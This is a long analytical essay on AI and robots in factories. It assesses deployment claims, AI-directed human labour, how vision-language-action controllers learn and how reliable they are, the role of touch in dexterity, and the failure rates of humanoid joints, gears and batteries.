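Few plant agents had got past the prototype stage by September 2025. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 systems found in a search of the research literature that month. Of these, 75% were at stages between laboratory validation and demonstration, and only eight (9.1%) had evidence close to real deployment. The survey covers energy networks and logistics as well as factories, so some of those eight may not be factory systems. Companies don't always publish what they use, so the true number of deployments is probably higher.

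Helping a user made up 31% of the purposes that Henkel and colleagues recorded, more than any other. Planning made up 6.5%, compared with 36% in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. Henkel and colleagues suggest that unreliable answers may explain the difference. Good conventional scheduling software also already exists, so a language model can add less to scheduling than to explaining an alarm to a technician.

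KUKA is one of the better-documented industrial users of AI for programming controllers. According to Tu and colleagues, programming and debugging the controllers for a typical custom project there takes about one person-month, and AI assistance cut development time by an average of 45% across several internal projects. That would reduce 20 working days to 11. KUKA reported the figure without giving the number of projects or a comparison group. One practitioner said that his team finished all the code for an urgent order in a day, but still had to go to the customer's site to commission the machine, which means getting it to work with its real sensors, motors and parts.

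Zhang repeats larger claims for a Siemens project at PepsiCo, where AI agents proposed changes to facilities and simulations checked them. The reported results are 20% more throughput and 10 to 15% less capital spending. Nobody appears to have checked these figures independently, and they don't separate the agents' contribution from that of simulation, which engineers used to find bottlenecks long before language models existed.

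### What people do in a factory without people

Xiaomi's phone plant in Beijing is probably the best-known factory said to run without people. In 2024, the company said it could operate around the clock without production workers and make about 10 million phones a year. That claim describes the production line during normal operation, and Xiaomi hasn't shown that machines also do the work that supports the line.

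Before a production line can start, engineers have to install the machines, align the cameras, teach the robots their positions and commission the controllers. They repeat much of this work at every changeover to a new product. A phone with a different camera housing or screw pattern, for example, needs new fixtures, new inspection images and changes to the controller code. Phone makers release new models every year, so engineers do this work regularly.

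Technicians also do the repairs, which software can schedule but not carry out. They usually clean lenses, replace worn grippers and clear jams as well.

Handling exceptions can take a lot of work even when each step rarely fails. If each phone went through 100 automated steps and each step worked 99.99% of the time, about 1% of phones would have a problem somewhere. At 10 million phones a year, that is around 270 a day. Machines could repeat the failed step for most of these phones, but people would have to examine the rest and decide whether a batch of components was at fault.

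The plant may still use very little labour per phone, which matters more commercially than whether the building is ever empty of people. For outsiders to measure that labour, Xiaomi would have to publish all the hours that technicians, engineers and outside contractors work for the plant, including during the weeks around a changeover.

### AI directs and people do the work

If AI becomes good at planning before robots become good at physical work, AI could plan factory work for people to carry out. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this AI-directed human labour in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated industry could grow. They expect it to come before factories that run entirely on robots, because it needs no advance in robot hardware.

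A worker might wear a camera and microphone so that an AI system can follow the job and give advice. It could tell a mechanic replacing a spindle bearing which bolt to loosen next, and warn them before they damage a seal. It could also compare thousands of repairs to improve the procedure, and have the right spare part ready. Today's agents, which mostly help users, are an early and much weaker form of such a system.

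Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output roughly tenfold. They multiply gains of about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run organisations and 2 times from additional manual workers, then round the result from 12 to 10. They describe the note as rough and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain.

The factor for workers comes from studies in which the best employees in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Good instructions could close much of that gap in jobs where people lose time because they don't know what to do. If a mechanic spends five hours of an eight-hour repair finding the fault, an instant, correct diagnosis would make the repair almost three times as fast. But if an assembler's hands are busy for 55 of every 60 seconds, better instructions can save at most the other five. And on a line with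 a fixed takt time, a faster worker has to wait for the next part unless the other stations speed up too. Assuming that the average worker's output would double therefore seems too optimistic for most production jobs.

The factor of 3 for organisations matters most and is the hardest to defend. According to Forethought, top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Part of that difference comes from things an AI manager could improve, such as poor schedules, late maintenance and repeated defects. The rest may come from newer machines, larger orders, better suppliers or products that sell at higher prices. An AI system can recommend that a small foundry buy an automated die-casting cell, but the foundry still has to pay for it and wait for delivery.

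An experiment in India nearly tested whether advice can close the gap. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen textile plants free management consulting and compared them with other plants. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reported that the advice raised productivity by 17% in the first year. That is a large gain for advice alone, but far short of threefold. AI could do better than the consultants because it could monitor every machine every day for years. Managers would still have to act on its recommendations, and some wouldn't.

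Multiplying the two factors probably also counts some of the difference twice. Good firms tend to attract good workers, so part of the threefold gap between firms may already reflect the gap between workers.

The last factor assumes that many office workers move to manual jobs once AI can do their old ones. Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output if they had to share the same machines. In a common textbook model where labour accounts for 60% of income, it would raise output by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. A workshop open eight hours a day could do better by adding a second shift, which isn't an option for a chip plant that already runs day and night. People would also have to accept the new jobs, perhaps in another city and for lower pay.

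If the three factors were 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5 instead of 2, 3 and 2, output would rise about threefold. These numbers are guesses, but they seem to fit better with fixed takt times, the Indian experiment and a limited stock of machines. A tenfold increase in output would also require roughly ten times as much aluminium, electricity and transport, unless factories wasted much less. Smelters and power stations can't expand that much just because their workers get better instructions.

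## How robots learn a factory task, and how often they succeed

To take over jobs that keep a worker's hands constantly busy, robots must do tasks that are hard to program step by step, such as seating a rubber seal or routing a cable. Learned controllers are the main way of attempting such tasks. The best ones in 2026 succeed more than 90% of the time at several difficult household and packing tasks. That is a big advance, but a factory station with a one-minute cycle and a 90% success rate would fail about 48 times in an eight-hour shift.

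### From camera images to movements

Most learned controllers are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers make them by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further to output robot movements. Google introduced this approach in July 2023 with RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. In one test, researchers told a robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and it carried the can towards her photograph. She was not in the robot data, so the model must have learned to recognise her from its internet training.

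Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs for many kinds of robot, has published details of how its recent models work. With the controller that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, loading the gearbox housing would go roughly like this:

1. Cameras in front of the robot and on its wrists take pictures, and sensors report the position of every joint and of the gripper. The model also receives pictures from the last few seconds.
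2. A person gives an instruction, such as "load the housing". Another model can break it down into smaller steps, such as "pick up the casting".
3. The controller outputs 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so this is enough for one second.
4. Conventional control software drives the motors to the commanded positions.
5. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new sequence based on newer pictures, and the loop repeats.

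Planning a short sequence keeps the movement smooth while the model computes the next one. But for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds at a time, the robot follows commands based on old pictures. A casting that slips out of the gripper falls 44 cm in 0.3 seconds, so this kind of controller will rarely catch it and will have to pick it up again.

### Demonstrations, corrections and practice

Training for a new task usually starts with demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times, and the robot's neural network learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. *π\*0.6* (2025), a company post by Physical Intelligence about its model of the same name, says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that making it succeed every time is very hard.

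The main reason is that small errors compound. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off, the casting hangs at an angle. The demonstrations may contain no tilted castings, so the robot's next movement is likely to be worse, leaving it in a situation even less like its training data.

A person can watch the robot, take over when it goes wrong, and steer it back, which gives the network examples of how to recover from the mistakes it actually makes. However, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6*, the technical paper on the same model, that even experts don't correct consistently, and that taking over does little to improve subtler aspects of performance, such as speed.

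For those, the robot has to practise. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task on its own and learns from whether each attempt succeeded. It is hard to work out which movement caused the success or failure. In the company's example, a robot making coffee picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. That mistake causes a failure only later, when the basket won't go into the machine.

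The company's training method, Recap, handles this with a second network that estimates how many time steps remain until the task is finished. Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. The method then calculates the "advantage" of a movement:

advantage = points over the next N steps + estimated value afterwards − estimated value before

Suppose the network estimates that 400 steps remain, which is a value of −400. If it estimates 300 after the robot has taken 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = +50, so the robot did better than expected. If a bad grasp has raised the estimate to 500, the advantage is −150, and the grasp gets the blame before the attempt has even failed. (The numbers are invented, and the real system rescales the values.)

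Recap keeps both good and bad movements in the training data. It labels each movement's advantage as positive if the movement turned out better than expected, and negative if it didn't. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is working, its instructions include the positive label, so the model produces movements like those labeled positive in training.

### Coffee, laundry and cardboard boxes

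Amin and colleagues took a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and trained it further on individual tasks, using two fixed arms with two-finger grippers. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso or fold a T-shirt or shorts, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt, and 600 seconds to fold a cardboard box, label it and place it in a crate.

Practice and corrections more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and at the harder laundry task, compared with training the same model on demonstrations only. They also cut the failure rate about in half. The final success rate was above 90% for every task except the harder laundry task. When the robot failed at the box task, it had usually run out of time.

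The robot needed a moderate amount of practice. For the task with boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. In a narrower test, with one orange T-shirt that always started in the same position, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene before the next one.

The company also showed long runs. The robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in an unfamiliar home over more than two hours. In a factory, it assembled 59 boxes for chocolates. Amin and colleagues say it made espresso for 13 hours straight, but the company's post lists the run as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours.

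An uninterrupted run can still include failures. If each espresso took the full 200 seconds, the robot would make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and at a 95% success rate about 12 would fail. The robot was also slow by factory standards. The company's chart of boxes per hour only goes up to 16, so each finished box took at least 3.75 minutes. These runs show that the controller can run for hours, which few earlier demonstrations did, but not that it could keep up with a production line.

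### Results from 2026

π\*0.6 needed separate training for each task. Its successor π0.7, from April 2026, is a single model that did about as well as the specialised versions at espresso, laundry and boxes, and was faster at boxes and varied laundry. Ai and colleagues trained it partly on the earlier models' attempts, including the failures, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. In use, the prompt asks for fast, top-quality work without mistakes.

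π0.7 also coped better with new situations. It followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. It also folded a shirt with a pair of longer, heavier arms for which the company had no laundry data, and did about as well as expert human operators trying it with those arms for the first time. For a factory, this suggests that a new robot may not need new demonstrations of every job.

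The strongest result from a long run in commercial work comes from Ultra, a company that uses robots to pack online orders. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026) in February, Ultra reports a full shift of packing real customer orders at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model got stuck. If that figure is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of items, they helped with about 43 of 1,200, assuming 150 items an hour. That seems good enough to save a lot of labour, but the result covers only one shift and comes from the company that sells the robots.

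Weave, whose robots fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, reports that including its own data in the model's basic training halved interventions per load. Companies can also train these models on new tasks quickly. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that the robot maker Almond had a robot removing sharp edges from spacers, a real factory job, after four days of repeated training and testing. Most of the robots in that announcement depended on a model running in the cloud, and some had network connection problems. A plant would have to solve those problems before it could rely on such a robot.

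Success rates are much lower when robots must complete a whole task in new surroundings. Figure, a humanoid maker, tested its Helix 2.5 model on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to the robots. They completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A humanoid in *VioLA* (2026) did better, completing 31 of 35 trials without training for the specific tasks, but most of these were simple, such as closing a laptop or pushing a toy duck. It failed all five trials of an eighth task.

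Academic tests are also small. *SkipVLA* (2026) used 20 trials per task on a real arm, and *InternVLA-A1* (2026) used 30, including for sorting parts and picking up moving items. Those are enough trials to compare two controllers if one is much better, but far too few to show that either is ready for a production line.

General-purpose language models, which control robots by writing code, have recently become serious competitors to VLAs. Two of them, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now top an index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the top language model finished only one in ten, using about 30 minutes and $115 per finished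 task. Playground sells robot evaluations and designed the index itself, so its figures call for some caution. Still, because progress is this fast, even results from early 2026 may understate what robots can do now.

### What a success rate means over a shift

An 80% success rate is a reasonable research milestone but would be useless at most factory stations. A robot with a 60-second cycle runs 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If each cycle succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of failures is 480 × (1 − p), and the chance of a shift with no failures is p^480.

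| Cycle success rate | Expected failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failure | Average working time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | Practically zero | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 4.8 | 0.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | 62% | 17 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.048 | 95% | 167 hours |

Going from 90% to 99% success removes nine out of ten failures, and so does each further row. High reliability is harder to reach in tasks with many steps. If a task has ten steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole task works only about 90% of the time (0.99^10). For the whole task to work 99.9% of the time, each step has to work about 99.99% of the time.

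How reliable a robot has to be depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose 20 robots work separately, each attempts a task 480 times per shift, and 99% of attempts succeed. If a person needs three minutes to clear each fault, the 96 faults per shift take just under five hours to clear. One person could therefore look after all 20 robots, and a workshop might be very happy with that.

Robots need to be much more reliable on a connected line, where a failure at any station interrupts the cycle. In the theoretical paper *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, Fang, Tao and Li (2026) calculate that a line of 50 stations completes only about 60% of its cycles without a failure if each station works 99% of the time. At 99.9% per station, the line completes 95% of cycles without a failure, but that still leaves about 23 interrupted cycles per shift. At 99.99%, there are about two.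 Fang and colleagues suggest that remote staff could handle the failures at that rate, which is plausible if most of them don't require someone to remove a jammed part by hand.

### Why recovery can matter more than accuracy

A robot that makes more mistakes can be more useful than one that makes fewer, if it can detect and fix them. Suppose a robot grips the housing correctly 95% of the time, checks its grip, and tries once more if the first try failed. If the second try also works 95% of the time, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cycles, or 1.2 times per shift. A robot that grips correctly 99% of the time but can't try again fails 4.8 times per shift. The robot that retries has to be fast enough to fit the check and the second try within the takt time.

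Detection soon becomes the limiting factor. If the robot misses one in ten of its bad grips, about 2.4 per shift go undetected, compared with about 1.1 that it detects but can't fix. The undetected ones also tend to be worse. If the robot drops a casting and detects the mistake, it can pick up another. If it leaves a casting crooked in the fixture and the machine starts cutting, the plant may lose a cutter or damage the spindle.

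Learned controllers can already recover from some mistakes. π\*0.6 sometimes picked up two flattened boxes that had stuck together, and put the extra one back. A programmed arm would normally need a sensor and a separate routine for that case.

A failed attempt often makes the next one harder, but the retry calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that knocked a cup off the table on its first attempt to put it on a coaster. The next two attempts failed because the cup was no longer on the table.

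Repeated successes may not be independent either. *VILAS* (2026) reports 50 trials in which a robot tried to pick up grapes. With the π0.5 model, it picked up at least one grape in 84% of trials but two in a row in only 36%. If the second grasp had been as reliable as the first, it would have picked up two in a row in about 71% of trials (0.84 × 0.84). With both of the other models, the robot also did worse than this calculation predicts.

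A dirty lens, a worn gripper pad or a batch of warped castings can cause many failures close together. A robot with an average success rate of 99.9% could run perfectly for 19 shifts and then fail nine or ten times in the twentieth. Its share of perfect shifts would be higher than the 62% in the table, but the bad shift could stop production. If a dirty lens caused the failures, trying again wouldn't help until someone cleaned it. A plant therefore needs to know how clustered failures are as well as how many there are.

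### Does dexterity require touch?

Some roboticists doubt that more training of the current kind will get robots to these success rates on delicate work. Rodney Brooks (2025) argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. Brooks led a humanoid research group at MIT, and his companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

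His argument starts with speech recognition, image recognition and language models, where machine learning has worked best. Engineers first put the data for these systems into a form based on human perception or language, even though the systems seem to learn from raw data. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods from telephone engineering. People had spent a long time learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and text, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

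Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, some of which detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when the object starts to slip. Brooks concludes that video alone can't be enough to teach dexterity.

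Physical Intelligence's results count against a strong version of this claim. The controller in π\*0.6 received camera images and the positions of the joints and grippers, but no touch data. It could still press ground coffee into the portafilter and lock it into the machine, which takes a fair amount of force. Brooks had also pointed to a "robot Olympics" of everyday challenges proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported in a post on the Robot Olympics that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model.

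However, these robots learned from remote control and practice, while Brooks mainly criticizes training on videos of people. Figure's robots are a better test of that criticism. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* that the company planned to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. The model that achieved the 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes was trained on this kind of data, and an otherwise similar model without it succeeded 9% of the time. So recordings of people clearly help. But the robots were also trained for the specific tasks, and handling towels and beds doesn't take much precision. Holson estimated from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were working to within about 1 to 3 cm, which is precise enough to fold a towel but far too imprecise to fit a bearing.

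Researchers have made less progress on the alternative that Brooks favours, collecting touch data. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove. When the wearer moves their fingers, the robot's fingers move too, and touch sensors in the robot hand record the contact. The device lets researchers collect touch data along with movements, though Brooks considers it far from capturing everything a human hand senses. Factories can also use a simpler option, force sensors in the robot's wrist, which have long helped robots push pegs into holes. A robot pressing in a bearing may need only to detect that the force is rising too fast.

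The results of *Mind2Act World* (2026), a simulated benchmark, are consistent with Brooks's view but don't confirm it. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded at adjusting a resistance, but never at any of the five tasks that required continuous contact or carrying a load. However, a VLA called X-VLA succeeded at one of those five, folding cloth, in 192 of 300 attempts. Astra's failures therefore probably have a lot to do with how it controls the robot, since it took 9.2 seconds on average to respond, while the simulation was paused. The four VLAs had trouble tracing with a pen too, and succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 attempts. Missing touch data could be part of the reason, but the benchmark doesn't separate it from other causes.

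It is still unclear whether cameras and practice can make robots both fast and dependable at tight fits. The woman with numb fingertips lit the match, but a job that takes four times as long may no longer fit the takt time. A good test would be to have the same robot seat rubber seals for thousands of cycles with and without fingertip sensors, after the same amount of practice with each setup. Brooks is probably right that touch would help a lot with seals, cables and connectors. His argument is weaker for loading, packing and similar jobs, where a camera can usually detect a mistake and the robot often has time to correct it.

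## What breaks in a robot, and how often

Even a robot whose controller never made a mistake would stop when a gear, cable or battery failed. Ordinary industrial arms seldom break, and their makers quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. A humanoid with 30 joints has five times as many as a typical six-axis arm, and its joints carry rougher and less predictable loads. Hardly any public data shows how long humanoids run before they need repair, so most of what follows comes from parts catalogues, short laboratory tests and arithmetic.

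### Motors, gears and bearings

A robot joint usually consists of an electric motor, a gearbox that reduces the motor's speed to increase its force, bearings, and a sensor that measures the joint's position.

Heat is the main danger to the motor. Torque (turning force) is roughly proportional to the current, but heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so 20% more torque produces about 44% more heat. The motor heats up even when the robot holds a heavy casting without moving. The first sign of trouble is often that the control software cuts the motor's power or the joint has to rest. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a design paper, recommends planning a workstation around the robot's cooldown periods as well as people's rest breaks. It also lists joint wear, cable fatigue and worn seals among the long-term problems.

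Many robot joints use a strain-wave gear. Its wave generator is an oval hub with a thin ball bearing around it. The wave generator turns inside a flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the motor turns 100 times to turn the joint once. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but the cup bends twice with every turn of the motor. As the bearing and teeth wear, the joint gets rougher or noisier and the gripper starts to miss its position.

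In a planetary gearbox, several small gears roll between a central gear and an outer ring. Repeated loads pit the tooth surfaces and can eventually crack the teeth at their roots. The first sign of wear is usually looseness between the teeth, which makes the joint knock when it changes direction. Roller screws, which some humanoids have in their legs, convert a motor's rotation into a straight push. They spread the load over many threads, but dirt, dry grease or a sideways force can damage the contact surfaces. The motor then needs more current to make the same movement.

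Bearings wear in several ways at once. *Unified Embodiment Description for functional evaluation of used components* (2026) describes used spindle shafts on which rollers had polished the surface, pressure had deformed the steel, and hard particles had scratched it. Polishing and deformation build up gradually, but a particle can scratch a bearing at any time. The usual warning signs are vibration, heat and noise.

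### Hands, cables and sensors

*Aero Hand Open* (2026) points out that the hand is among the parts of a robot most exposed to damage. In many designs, motors pull the fingers closed with thin cords called tendons, which stretch and rub against their guides. The first symptom is slack, which makes the finger move late or stop short when the motor turns. *CRAFT* (2026) therefore tests a tendon-driven hand for slack and position errors over repeated grasps. Finger joints can also loosen, and hands with flexible hinges or rods can develop fatigue cracks.

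Most published endurance tests of robot hands are very short. The hand in *ORCA* (2025) made 2,250 grasps in two and a half hours, and the researchers stopped there because they considered that enough. A finger in *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) completed 5,400 movements in three hours without failing. A factory hand making one grasp per 60-second cycle would reach those counts in about 5 and 11 shifts. *PHD-Hand* (2026) reports around 200 hours of tests on one prototype, but a proper fatigue study is still to come.

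*Aero Hand Open* reports a more demanding test of more than 400,000 cycles, or over 90 hours of continuous movement. At one grasp a minute, that equals about 830 shifts. But the hand went from fully open to fully closed, so it presumably wasn't holding anything as heavy as a casting, and 90 hours in a laboratory is little evidence of how it would withstand two years of oil and metal chips.

Cables fail because they bend every time a joint moves. Individual copper strands break before the whole cable does, so a camera may cut out only when the wrist is in one position. A technician can spend longer finding this kind of fault than fixing it.

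Sensors can be just as misleading, because they still give readings after they drift. If a shoulder sensor is wrong by 0.1 degrees, a hand 70 cm away is off by about 1.2 mm. Every part of the robot appears to work, but the housing sits crooked in its fixture. SAIAS's *Testing and Evaluation of Mean Time Between Failures for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a draft standard from Shanghai's AI industry association, lists 32 typical faults. They include blurred camera images, trembling joints, late commands, failed touch sensors and wrong decisions by the neural network.

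One fault can also look like another. Electronics360's *Reliability is the defining challenge for the next generation of robotics* (2026) summarises a white paper in which the test-equipment maker HBK argues that mechanical wear, electronics, sensing and control affect one another. For example, a worn gear might shake the wrist camera and blur its picture, causing the robot to miss its grip.

### How load shortens a gear's life

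Harmonic Drive's *Gear Units CSF-2UP*, a catalogue of small strain-wave gears, gives a rated life of 7,000 hours. By then, 10% of the gears will have failed. The average life is 35,000 hours. Both figures apply at the rated torque and speed, and the life at other loads is:

life = rated life × (rated torque / average torque)^3 × (rated speed / average speed)

If a joint carries 20% more than its rated torque, its gear's life falls to (1/1.2)^3, or about 58%, of the rated life. Ten percent of the gears will then have failed after about 4,050 hours instead of 7,000. At 20% less than the rated torque, the gear lasts almost twice its rated life.

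Because the formula cubes the torque, short periods of heavy load shorten a gear's life disproportionately. Suppose a gear spends 90% of its turns at 0.8 times its rated torque and 10% at twice its rated torque. The cube root of the average of the cubes is 1.08, so the gear lasts only 79% of its rated life, even though its ordinary average torque is 0.92 times the rated value. If it ran at 0.8 times its rated torque throughout, it would last 195% of its rated life.

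A lower speed can compensate for a higher load. In a worked example in Harmonic Drive's German catalogue (2014), a gear rated for 294 newton-metres (Nm) carries an average of 319 Nm. Its motor averages 1,440 revolutions per minute instead of the rated 2,000, and the gear's calculated average life is about 38,000 hours, slightly more than the standard 35,000.

These figures cover the wave-generator bearing, which normally wears out first. They don't cover the lubricant, and they assume that shocks stay within limits. In the same example, the gear can withstand 1,190 emergency stops that each put 500 Nm of torque on it for 0.15 seconds. After that, the flexible cup may crack from fatigue. If a humanoid stumbled that hard five times a day, it would reach that number in about eight months.

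A 10% failure rate for each gear also implies a much higher failure rate for a whole robot. If a robot had 30 such gears, each running at its rated load, the chance that all of them survived 7,000 hours would be 0.9^30, or about 4%.

### Why humanoid joints are harder to protect

A fixed arm usually repeats one program, so its engineers can calculate the torque at every point in the cycle and choose a larger gear if necessary. In a humanoid, a larger gear adds weight that the other joints have to carry, so designers have less room for a safety margin. If the robot loads housings in the morning and moves crates in the afternoon, they also can't calculate its average torque without knowing how much of each it will do.

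Walking adds an impact at every step. To calculate the life of a joint's output bearing, Harmonic Drive multiplies the load by 1 to 1.2 for smooth running and by 1.5 to 3 when there are impacts or vibration. For the type of bearing common in these gears, life is inversely proportional to load raised to the power 10/3. A factor of 1.5 therefore leaves about 26% of the life expected at a factor of 1, and a factor of 3 leaves less than 3%.

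*MOBIUS* (2025) estimates gear life for an actual walking robot, a small machine that can also crawl, climb and roll. Its spur gears should last about 280,000 load cycles at the peak torque of two-legged walking. If the same tooth took one such peak every second, the gear would last about 78 hours. The researchers had seen gears fail in their experiments and added bearings to prevent it. The gears are ordinary steel, chosen for low weight, so better gears in a factory humanoid should last much longer, but they would fail in a similar way.

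Standing still causes wear too, because a balancing robot constantly makes tiny corrections. Harmonic Drive warns that swings of less than 5 degrees can damage the output bearing because they don't spread the lubricant properly. Robots on wheels avoid many of these problems, which is a good reason to use wheels instead of legs where the floor is flat.

Unlike a fixed arm, a humanoid can also fall over. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) recorded 38 falls by a small, light research robot without arms. Only two caused hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, and in most cases the robot could continue within five seconds. That is encouraging, but a full-size humanoid carrying a casting is heavier, so a fall could do more harm to its hands, cameras and battery, and to anyone standing nearby.

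### From one joint to a whole robot

If the failure of any one joint stops the robot, the joints' failure rates add up. A joint with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10,000 hours fails at a rate of 1/10,000 per hour. A robot with 30 such joints fails at a rate of 30/10,000 per hour, so its MTBF is about 333 hours, or three weeks at 16 hours a day. Failures in the hands, cameras, cables, computer and battery would shorten that further. Some failures would matter less, since a robot with a stiff neck joint can often finish its shift, but few makers would want a humanoid to keep walking on a damaged knee.

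The Shanghai draft sets a target mean time between failures (MTBF) of at least 1,000 hours for a humanoid. For a robot with 30 joints to meet it, each joint would need an MTBF of 30,000 hours, even if nothing else failed. The draft also counts a minor fault as only 0.2 of a failure, so a robot that meets the target could need attention more often than every 1,000 hours.

These calculations and the Shanghai draft both assume that failures are equally likely at any time, although the draft allows other models when wear becomes visible. But gears wear out, so a factory that bought 100 humanoids at once might have a good first year and then lose many similar joints within a few months, unless it replaced them early.

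At an MTBF of 333 hours, 100 humanoids working 16 hours a day would have about five failures a day. If each took a technician four hours to fix, repairs would need about 20 hours of labour a day. That is small compared with the robots' 1,600 working hours, so repair labour probably wouldn't ruin the case for humanoids. It matters much more whether the rest of the plant has to wait during repairs.

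### What the figures for industrial arms leave out

Manufacturers claim far better reliability for industrial arms. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that makers were claiming a mean time between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours in 2019. KUKA's *Sustainably cost-efficient* (2021) claims 400,000 hours for one series of arms.

KUKA's number means that a plant with 100 arms, each running 8,000 hours a year, should expect about two failures a year while the arms are within their service life. The number equals about 46 years of non-stop work, but it isn't an estimate of how long one arm will last. The arms also need maintenance, including an oil change every 20,000 hours. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* describes a conventional schedule of one service a year or every 20,000 hours, however hard each robot has worked.

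Having more joints only partly explains why humanoids fail more often than robot arms. Suppose a six-axis arm has a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 hours and only its joints fail. Each joint then has an MTBF of 240,000 hours, and a humanoid with 30 equally reliable joints would have an MTBF of 8,000 hours. A humanoid that fails every few hundred hours must therefore have much less reliable parts or put them under much more strain.

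An arm's MTBF also leaves out most of what stops a robot cell, including failures of grippers, hoses, external cables, feeders, conveyors and door sensors. Sickler cites a study of more than 400 factories in which robot cells worked 88% of the time and stopped every 87 minutes on average. About 80% of the stops had nothing to do with the robot, and people fixed three-quarters of those within 12 minutes. Nearly half of the robot's own faults were positioning problems, often caused by bumped equipment or worn parts.

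Sickler ran a company that sold robot monitoring, so he had a reason to emphasise stoppages. His overall figures are consistent, because a stop every 87 minutes and 88% availability imply an average repair of about 12 minutes. His split by cause is harder to believe. He attributes 20% of the stops to the robot and a quarter of those to broken robot parts. Those shares would mean an arm breaks about every 29 hours, whereas makers claim tens of thousands of hours between failures. Some of the shares may describe lost time instead of the number of stops, or the study may include much older equipment. The study is still good evidence that an arm's MTBF is a poor predictor of how often its cell will stop.

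### What anyone has published about humanoids

No maker or customer appears to have published a log of humanoids at work that gives the operating hours, every failure and the repair times. IIoT World, a trade site, reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has operated for more than 65,000 hours across its customers' sites. Calculating the mean time between failures also requires the number of failures. The mean would be about 1,000 hours with 65 failures, but about 100 hours with 650.

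Researchers have little incentive to run a robot until it breaks, because they may own only one. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) did not repeatedly test a humanoid walking through doors, since a bad fall could have damaged it beyond repair and prevented other experiments. Skipping the tests most likely to cause damage makes robots look more reliable than they are.

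*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) leaves availability to a follow-up study, but reports that a humanoid came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 tests in which the researchers cut its communications. A fixed arm can usually stop by cutting its power and applying its brakes, but a standing humanoid needs working motors to stay up, so a failure in a leg joint may also make it fall.

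One of the few counts that separate hardware failures from software failures comes from a robot that plays tabletop games. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026) attributes 11 failures to hardware, such as inconsistent gripping, and 9 to perception or reasoning. Minor hardware errors became more frequent after about 20,000 seconds (five and a half hours) of continuous operation, well short of a full factory shift. The sample is tiny and the robot isn't a humanoid, but the counts suggest that a large share of failures would remain even with better AI models.

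### Batteries

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while shifts last eight to twelve, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. McKinsey considers the battery the main obstacle to running them for a full shift.

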